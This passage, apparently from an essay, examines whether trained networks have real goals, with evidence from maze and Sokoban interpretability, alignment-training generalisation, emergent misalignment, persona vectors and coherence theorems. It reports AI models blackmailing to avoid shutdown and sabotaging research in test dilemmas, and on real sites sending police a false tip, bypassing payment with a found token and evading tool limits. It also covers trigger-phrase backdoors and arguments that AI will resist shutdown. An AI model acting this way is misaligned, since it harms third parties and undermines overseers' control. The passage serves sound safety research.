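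The researchers then examined a layer halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, by recording where the cheese is.

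Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. This fits poorly with Smolensky's expectation that individual units would not stand for familiar concepts. "There is cheese here" is a fairly good description of what that activation contributes. But 11 channels carry overlapping information. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more effectively than editing all 11, so the network must have had other ways of finding cheese that the researchers had not identified.

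Some of the interventions worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They did the same for the corner, where adding the difference made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. If the network stored the strength of each goal as an adjustable number, both adding and subtracting should have worked, unless the number was already near its limit.

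### Shard theory

Context-dependent goals are central to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. Turner later supervised the maze study. The theory is mainly about people. It holds that past rewards form "shards", which influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this forms a shard that favours friendship in similar circumstances.

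Pope and Turner also describe a baby who likes juice. The baby gets juice by grabbing a nearby pouch, by moving around to look for one and, later, by working out where one might be. The baby ends up with a group of habits and abilities that often act together, and "wants juice" summarises them. *Shard Theory*, an overview from August 2022, applies the same account to artificial agents and aims to explain how an agent's history of rewards shapes the values it learns.

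Shards resemble Smolensky's soft constraints, because the agent's behaviour depends on all the active shards together. When these shards agree, the agent behaves as if it had a single goal, but when an unusual situation activates a different combination, the agent may behave as if it had a different goal.

The maze network behaves much as shard theory suggests it would, but this gives the theory only limited support. The theory has no precise account of which computations make up a shard or when two rewards are similar enough to strengthen the same one, so a researcher could explain almost any change in behaviour by adding a shard. The result for straight-line distance is more informative, because a single goal with a sensible route-planner would not have produced it.

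*Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 critique, objects that the theory neglects top-down influences on how the brain learns what to value. The objection probably matters less for a maze network than for people, who can think about their values and decide to change them.

### Networks that make plans

The strongest evidence against treating learned goals as only summaries of behaviour comes from networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull a box back, so one careless move can make a level impossible to finish. A network that only reacted to its immediate surroundings would often get stuck.

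In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They trained linear classifiers to predict from the network's activations for each square whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets before the network had made the moves.

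When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate. The network seemed to extend them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels it began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. The network normally took the short way. They changed its activations to mark the short way as unused and give the long way the right first step. When they changed the last layer, the network itself took the long way and solved the level in 98.8 percent of trials. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size gave 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

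*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar plans in a network of the same design, with 1.29 million weights. The researchers could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, and its plan changed faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers forced it onto a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

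That last result is especially hard to explain as a fixed habit, because the network reached the same outcome by another route after a disturbance. Doing so is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal. The network also has internal states that represent the route and help cause its moves, so the description "it is trying to get the boxes onto the targets" covers part of how the network works as well as what it tends to achieve.

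It is unclear whether the network implements that goal exactly. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no record of the values of different plans, or any mechanism for comparing them, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues thought it does evaluate its plans, because it abandons routes that turn out to be blocked.

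*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests how both could be right. The paper found that individual channels record the direction a box will move from each square. Some weights extend routes one square at a time from the boxes and the targets. An obstacle produces negative activations, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. The network can therefore reject a bad plan without giving each plan a score.

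As in Smolensky's circuit network, the solution spreads outwards from what the problem specifies. The weights apply the same local operations everywhere on the board, and together these operations produce a plan. The weights and operations do not contain a more precise version of the goal "get the boxes onto the targets".

The description in terms of plans is also approximate. The researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased these channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels still reduced the share by 10.5 percent, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of these 37. Changing the channels for box movements produced the intended move in 86.3 percent of cases.

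The plans also work only within a certain range. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it solved a 40-by-40 level only after the researchers took the weights that extend routes and multiplied them by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable. Someone who knew only that the network makes plans would not have known that it needed this adjustment.

Finding an explicit plan in a network also doesn't show what the network's goal is. A network could plan carefully and still head for the right-hand wall instead of the coin. The Sokoban studies are therefore evidence against a sweeping version of the third premise, that nothing inside a trained network corresponds to pursuing a goal, but they don't affect the fourth premise.

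### Whether predicting well is enough

Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, would reject the contrast between having a goal and merely behaving as if one had it. On their view, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett's defence of beliefs and desires as real patterns belongs to the same tradition.

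Language models sometimes seem to refer to things that nobody has referred to before. This is puzzling if they only pass on meanings that people have created, as a photocopier does. Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to solve the puzzle. Models could refer to new things if they had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own, and interpretationists can accept this explanation without first showing that the models are conscious.

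For an interpretationist, a goal can be a summary of behaviour and still be real. The description of the goal can be rough, just as a bar code with some wrong dots is still a bar code, and the system does not need an inner sentence that states the goal.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that trained networks have no goals, but it doesn't solve the problem of unusual situations. On CoinRun's training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right" predict behaviour equally well. If only those levels count, an interpretationist has to say that the agent has both goals or that there is no fact about which one it has. If other possible levels also count, the agent never wanted the coin, and nobody could have known this from its behaviour in training. The argument's conclusion holds either way, because the description people were using still fails when someone moves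 the coin.

Interpretationism also needs a standard for explaining behaviour well. Langosco and colleagues offer one, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau, who ran the calculations for their paper. It compares two hypotheses about a path through a small grid. On the first, an "agent" is trying to reach some square. On the second, a "device" follows a fixed policy without regard to any goal. Each hypothesis gives the path a probability:

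*P*(path | agent) = Σ *P*(goal) × *P*(path | goal)

*P*(path | device) = Σ *P*(policy) × *P*(path | policy)

The sums run over all possible goals and all possible policies. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, which one can read as the length of the path's description, as in Dennett's test. A smaller number is better.

| Behaviour after a change to the grid | Described as an agent | Described as a device |
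|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to the place where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets lost when it starts from a new place | 72 | 69 |

By this standard, a system that goes to the wrong place can still have a goal, while a system that gets lost is better described without a goal. The method correctly separated these two kinds of failure, but only in a grid where every possible goal was a single square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide which goals to include and how probable each one is. If the right goal is left out, the method could wrongly classify a goal-directed system as a device.

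A related objection is that interpretationism ascribes goals too freely. Lederman and Mahowald accept that, on this view, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises the problem for the philosopher David Chalmers's "quasi-desires". ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements into questions, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels that the difference between ELIZA and a language model is more than one of degree.

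The comparison of agents and devices offers a partial answer. ELIZA's rules are short and predict its replies exactly, so ascribing curiosity to it makes the description no shorter. Adding a goal to "water flows downhill" likewise does nothing to improve the description of a river. For a language model, nobody has a comparably short description that leaves out goals. But whether a system has a goal then depends on how hard it is to describe in other terms, and Congdon finds that kind of dependence unsatisfying.

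Other philosophers also ask for evidence from inside the system. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, focuses on whether the models converse for reasons, as people do when they ask a question because they want to know the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet important conditions for having representations, according to several theories of representation. Having representations does not by itself give the models desires, since a map represents a city but has no desires.

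*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers cannot identify a desire from a network's internal states without evidence about its behaviour. For example, eleven of the maze network's channels record where the cheese is, but a network that had learned to avoid cheese would need the same information. Only the network's movements show that the cheese attracts it. But its movements in ordinary mazes would not have revealed that changing one activation could send it somewhere else.

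## Whether trained values hold in unfamiliar situations

The CoinRun and Sokoban agents each had a single task. Developers of language models want broader traits, such as honesty or unwillingness to hurt people, to hold in any conversation or job. "It is honest" is a conceptual-level description, like "it wants the coin", and both are used to predict behavior in situations that training never covered.

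A model could fit the description "honest" for two different reasons. Honesty might be a compact trait, meaning that one component of the network influences what the model does in many situations. Or it might be a patchwork of separate tendencies, each tied to the contexts in which training produced it, which together look like one value as long as the contexts are familiar. One way to tell these apart is to retrain the model to behave differently in one kind of situation and check whether its behaviour changes in others. It should change if honesty is a compact trait, but not if it is a patchwork.

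### Passing the test without changing much else

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers give it alignment training to make it behave as they intend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the insides of these models and helps investigate their misbehaviour, so the judgement is informed, but it is very general.

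Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how a model behaves in three fictional dilemmas where it works as an agent, with tools such as email, and can protect itself or advance its assigned goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, it could prevent its shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22 percent of the time, averaged over the three dilemmas.

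The researchers first had Claude generate similar dilemmas in bulk, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned the model on those. The rate fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to avoid deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant resisted in every transcript of both sets, but in the new set it tended to explain its ethical reasons. Training on the new set lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and training on nearly three times as much of the same material lowered it to about 1 percent.

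The training eventually worked on this test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released Anthropic model trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. The training made "this model behaves ethically" accurate in more situations, but mainly in ones like those the researchers were measuring.

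Other results in the paper show that the models' behavior also depended on details of context that should be ethically irrelevant. In the research dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about Claude's values, experimental models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations also slightly improved behavior in the dilemmas, although the tools were of no use in those conversations.

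Kutasov and colleagues attribute these results to a gap in the earlier training, since almost all of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. Given an agent's job and a dramatic situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. On this account, the model's behavior was a patchwork, at least in this test, because it had learned how Claude behaves in a chat and fell back on other patterns where that did not clearly apply.

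### Training that carried over

The same paper contains the best evidence on the other side. The researchers wrote a second training set in which a user has the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. It has no tools, faces no threat and takes no action of its own. The table compares this training with the earlier attempts.

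| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set matched the best result using about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also scored best among those compared on an older version of the broad audit. Changing how a model advises other people should not have changed how it acts as an agent unless both depend on something they share, so a pure patchwork of separate behaviors would not produce this result.

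The effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice, not just on the subject of the conversations. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training.

They also tried training on documents instead of example conversations. They took a model that had only learned to predict text, trained it on articles discussing Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then gave it a short course of ordinary chat training. A large, carefully built set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Models that could recall the constitution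 better also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence that they had done more than memorise it.

A rate of 19 percent is still high, and it's not clear how robust the effect is. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs to shape their behavior. The documents about misaligned AIs made the model less aligned in tests that resembled those documents, but most of this effect vanished after reasoning training. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on the two kinds of documents scored about the same.

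The two groups used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't strictly conflict. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but they used environments that reward harmless behaviour, which they had chosen as the most likely to reduce misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers is a harder test of whether values persist, and is closer to what OpenAI did.

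Training on cases that resemble a test can also improve behaviour beyond that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents tuned their methods on several public tests at once. The best methods also reduced the failures on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' negative result if "deception" describes a fairly compact pattern of behaviour and "misbehaviour in general" does not. A model could be consistently honest across many tests and still be unreliable about keeping within its permissions.

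### Restrictions on real websites

All of the evidence above comes from tests that researchers designed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade a browsing tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

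In one case, a model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On a police page about an unsolved killing, it submitted an invented tip, written as though by a possible witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A person who cared about not misleading the police would not have sent the tip, even without a rule against submitting forms.

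According to Anthropic, Claude appears to have been producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, the model's honesty may not have extended to this context, or it may have had a general tendency to avoid deception but failed to classify the form as a message that someone would read and believe. These two failures look the same from the outside but call for different remedies, because strengthening honesty would do little for a model that does not recognize when honesty matters.

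In another case, a model was helping a researcher with a statistics project and needed records that a state agency charges for. It found an access token in the agency's public dashboard and used it to get the data without paying. Anthropic classes most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Persistence is an equally broad trait description, and developers want the trait when a program won't run or a search turns up nothing. "Claude respects restrictions" and "Claude finds a way to finish the job" may both predict its behaviour well on ordinary tasks, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. The two descriptions conflict when a task can be finished only by breaking a restriction.

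These incidents show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. They matter because nobody at Anthropic had set out to create them. The company responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny notes that the company acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient.

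### When bad behaviour spreads

Narrow training can make a model behave worse in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. Nothing in the data concerned ethics or the place of AI in society. Yet when asked about unrelated matters, the fine-tuned model sometimes recommended dangerous activities or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

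Insecure code alone does not have this effect. When the researchers trained another copy on the same code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for teaching a computer security class, that copy did not become broadly misaligned. The assistant's output was the same in both datasets, and only what it implied about the assistant differed.

Other groups soon found the effect elsewhere. Soligo (2025) collected 400 answers to eight open-ended questions from each training run and had a language model grade them. Every model tested became misaligned beyond the subject it was trained on, but its answers stayed coherent. The answers included advice that doctors should perform unnecessary surgery for extra money and a claim that men are leaders whom women must support. *Selective Generalization* reproduced the effect in a model with 8 billion weights by training it on harmful medical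 advice, then examined methods for confining the harm to medicine.

It is puzzling that the harm spreads beyond medicine, since the training data give no reason to change the model's answers on other subjects. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues confined it to medicine by adding a penalty for changing those other answers, but the general change fitted the medical training data better than the confined one. A network that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine, and learning only the first seems to be easier.

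Two details make this less of a compact trait than it appears. The misaligned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about four times out of five on questions selected to bring out the problem, so "it is malicious" describes a shift in probabilities and would be a poor guide to any single answer. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. These models gave misaligned answers to the main questions about half the time with the phrase, but less than 0.1 percent of the time without it. The misbehaviour covered as broad a range of subjects as before, even though it depended on a meaningless phrase.

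### Directions that can be turned up and down

Several groups have looked for what changes inside these models. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model that Soligo uses as an example, each layer's activations form a vector of 5,120 numbers. A direction is another vector of the same length that specifies how much to change each activation relative to the others.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a simple way to find one. The researchers take a trait such as malice, flattery or the tendency to make up facts, and prompt a model with instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it. They then compare the activations:

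direction = average activations when the trait appears − average activations when it doesn't

Suppose a layer had only two units, with average activations of (4, 1) during malicious answers and (2, 2) otherwise. The direction would be (2, −1). To steer the model, the researchers add some multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

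With a strength of 0.5, activations of (1, 3) become (2, 2.5). A positive strength made the models show more of the trait, and a negative strength made them show less. Fine-tuning also moved the models along these directions, and the further a model moved, the more it showed the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) started from the activations instead of a named trait. The researchers broke the activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once, and looked for those whose activity increased most when GPT-4o became misaligned. The one that stood out, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models made such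 answers less common. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that such directions are partly shared between models. They took a direction from one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different data, which greatly reduced the others' misalignment too.

These experiments answer, for traits, the objection that Antony and Levine raised about rules. A trait description that fitted only a model's outputs would not show what to change inside the network to get a different answer. But if a certain direction carries malice, strengthening it should make answers more malicious about medicine, money and politics alike, and weakening it should make them less malicious. Causal abstraction tests predictions of this kind. A trait description that passes has causal content, because it names one of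 the causes of the behaviour.

The test needs both steps. Adding a direction shows that it can produce the behaviour, but a researcher might be creating an effect that never occurs naturally, as with the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues built. Removing the direction from a model that already misbehaves gives better evidence that the model was relying on it. The persona directions had the expected effect both when added and when removed, unlike the cheese intervention in the maze-solving network.

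*Persona Vectors* describes a more surprising test. The researchers pushed a model towards a bad trait while fine-tuning it on data that would normally instil that trait, then stopped pushing. The model ended up with less of the trait than it would have had without the push. This makes sense if the trait is a quantity that training adjusts. When the push already supplies the trait needed to fit the training examples, the errors are smaller, so training changes the weights less in that direction.

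These descriptions are approximate in several ways. The OpenAI researchers found several features related to misalignment, and the toxic persona was only the most powerful. The persona vectors distinguished well between conversations with very different instructions but less well between conversations with the same instructions, where someone watching for subtle changes would most need them. Strong steering can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, so the steering direction affects more than the trait. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant shift in a model's activations, even on unrelated text, which may make a single direction easier to find in these experimental models than in a model with varied training.

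The direction the OpenAI researchers found seems closest to a capacity to write like a villain, which any model trained on novels needs. Such a direction does not amount to a value. The safety question is when the model uses this capacity in its own conduct, and the direction alone is not enough to answer it.

### Compact parts with contextual triggers

The evidence fits together better if the "compact trait" and "patchwork" descriptions are compatible. A network could contain a fairly compact component for a way of behaving, along with many untidy learned conditions that determine when the component becomes active. The clearest example is the models with a trigger phrase, in which one specific phrase switched on a broad pattern of behaviour. Claude's better behaviour in stories where the AI is named Claude could work in the same way, with some contexts activating a well-formed character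 more strongly than others do.

On this view, the success of training depends on whether it changes the component, the conditions or only a particular response. That might explain why Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt achieved so little. Claude had written those transcripts itself and already resisted the temptation most of the time, so there were few errors for training to correct. The transcripts also fit several descriptions of the assistant, including "it refuses this sort of offer". Transcripts with reasons fit fewer of these descriptions, and good advice on many subjects fits fewer still. The same principle could explain why training on insecure code for an unsuspecting user had different effects from training on insecure code for a class, since the stated purpose changed what kind of assistant would write it.

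This is an interpretation of separate studies, none of which tested it directly. Researchers could test it by measuring a set of persona directions in models given each kind of training, both in the dilemmas and in situations far from them. If training on advice changes a shared component, activity along some direction should shift in all of these situations. Training on dilemmas alone should shift it mainly in the dilemmas. If neither kind of training shifts activity along any of the directions, that would suggest that the good behaviour comes from somewhere else, and that the directions found so far describe bad conduct better than good.

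### Whether written principles make values more exact

AI companies increasingly write down the values and rules they want their models to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Because a written principle has definite wording, one might hope that training a model on it would replace a loose set of tendencies with something closer to a rule.

Written principles can influence which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specifications. The examples, like CoinRun's training levels, were consistent with more than one value, and the documents helped determine which one the models learned.

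But choosing between values does not make them exact. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues looked for cases that models' specifications do not settle. From a list of more than 3,000 values, they generated over 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other. For example, a user might ask for help setting different prices for regions with different incomes, where business success conflicts with fairness. Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured each value and found more than 70,000 cases in which the models diverged substantially.

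Disagreement between different companies' models proves little about any one specification, since each company trains its models on its own principles and may want different things. The researchers made a more informative comparison by checking five OpenAI models against the company's published Model Spec. On requests where models disagreed strongly, all five violated the specification at once 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. In some of these cases, principles contradicted each other. In others, the wording was ambiguous or didn't indicate which of several acceptable answers was best.

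Three other models judged whether each answer complied with the specification. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So part of the imprecision is in the specification itself. When careful readers disagree about what a principle requires, there is no exact value for training to instil, however well the model learns the text.

The study was designed to find conflicts between principles, so it does not show that specifications fail in everyday use. Many requests involve only one principle, and a flat prohibition can be quite exact within its scope. But the principles that conflicted behave more like soft constraints than hard rules, and the specification rarely states how much each one should count. Smolensky argued that even a conscious rule-follower retrieves its rules intuitively. Similarly, a model that has memorized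 every principle still depends on its network weights to apply the relevant one.

Developers can settle a known conflict between principles by stating which takes priority, and this probably makes behaviour more predictable in the cases they have in mind. It would not have prevented the false police tip, because the instructions in that case did not conflict and the model followed them to the letter. Whoever wrote them had not thought of forms, and the model's trained values did not make up for the omission.

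## What approximate goals imply for coherent agency

Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a capable system will not only have goals but also be coherent, meaning that its preferences fit together well enough for a single utility function to represent them. The maze-solving network, whose choices depended on the straight-line distance to the cheese, did not look coherent in this sense. Neither did the Claude models that behaved worse when the AI in a story had another name. Whether this matters depends on what coherence requires and how strongly anything pushes AI systems towards it.

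### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave coherence its standard definition in the 1940s. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out their four axioms, which in plain words are:

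- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

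Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *U* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

*U*(lottery) = Σ *P*(outcome) × *U*(outcome)

Suppose an agent's utilities are 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for water. It will prefer a guaranteed coffee to a 50 percent chance of tea (with water otherwise), because 0.6 is more than 0.5. It will give up the coffee for a 70 percent chance of tea.

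The theorem doesn't require anything inside the agent to calculate these numbers. A utility function summarises preferences, just as a goal description can summarise behaviour. But the theorem is about exact summaries, so if the agent's preferences break an axiom anywhere, even in a choice it will never face, no utility function represents all of them.

### The argument that capable agents will be coherent

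Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. It starts with water and pays a cent to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for water. It ends up with the water it started with and three cents less. Anyone who knows its preferences can repeat the trades, which philosophers call a money pump.

Stephen Omohundro used this kind of reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early paper on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that a system can represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. Thornley reconstructs the general argument as follows:

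1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which is one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument often add that such systems will seek power and resources, and will resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

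In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales argues against three claims that, according to Harris's summary of the paper, would together make advanced AI predictable: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed the link between coherence and goals in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that for any history of behaviour, there is a utility function that rates that history above every other. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Since not all behaviour is goal-directed, a system can maximise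 a utility function without pursuing a goal.

Even the money pump argument depends on what the agent cares about. The agent that paid three cents to end up with the same glass of water may enjoy swapping drinks, just as people pay for a ride on a merry-go-round that leaves them where they started. To call the agent irrational, we have to assume it cares only about which drink and how much money it ends up with. That assumption is reasonable for most agents that anyone would worry about, but it isn't one of the axioms.

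*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to require a simple utility function. A function that lists what the robot did is no shorter than a record of the twitches, so it fails Dennett's compression test. "It wants the boxes on the targets" is a short description that predicts a great deal about the Sokoban network, including how it recovers from interference. But then the system looks goal-directed because its utility function is simple, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

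Grace (2021) defends a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An incoherent agent will, at least in some situations, make choices that are worse by its own standards than others it could have made. An agent that notices this has a reason to change, so there may be pressure towards coherence even if no theorem guarantees that the agent will become coherent. The strength of this pressure depends on how often the agent meets those situations and how much it loses in them.

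### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the first premise. He examined the theorems that people cite in support of it and found that none of them states it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, and they show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. But they don't constrain the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

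Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has what he calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first if it gains a dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Their preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

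In a money pump, such a person can take the egg now, or give it up and then choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. They don't prefer the egg to the album, so they might give it up. They also don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so they might then choose the egg minus a dollar and lose a dollar for nothing.

They can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would take the album. Thornley proves that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness without ever making it act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent has no utility function but still can't be exploited in this way. He has since proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so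 that they accept being shut down.

Gaps are what one might expect from a system with several context-dependent goals, as in shard theory. If one tendency favours the egg, another favours the album, and the system acts only when both agree, adding a dollar to one item won't bring them into agreement. But not every policy for handling gaps is safe. Thornley discusses John Wentworth's suggestion that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. An agent that follows this policy keeps the egg when offered the album, so it misses a free dollar if the next offer would have been to exchange the album for the egg plus a dollar. Thornley's own policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down, which a language model that starts each conversation afresh may be unable to do.

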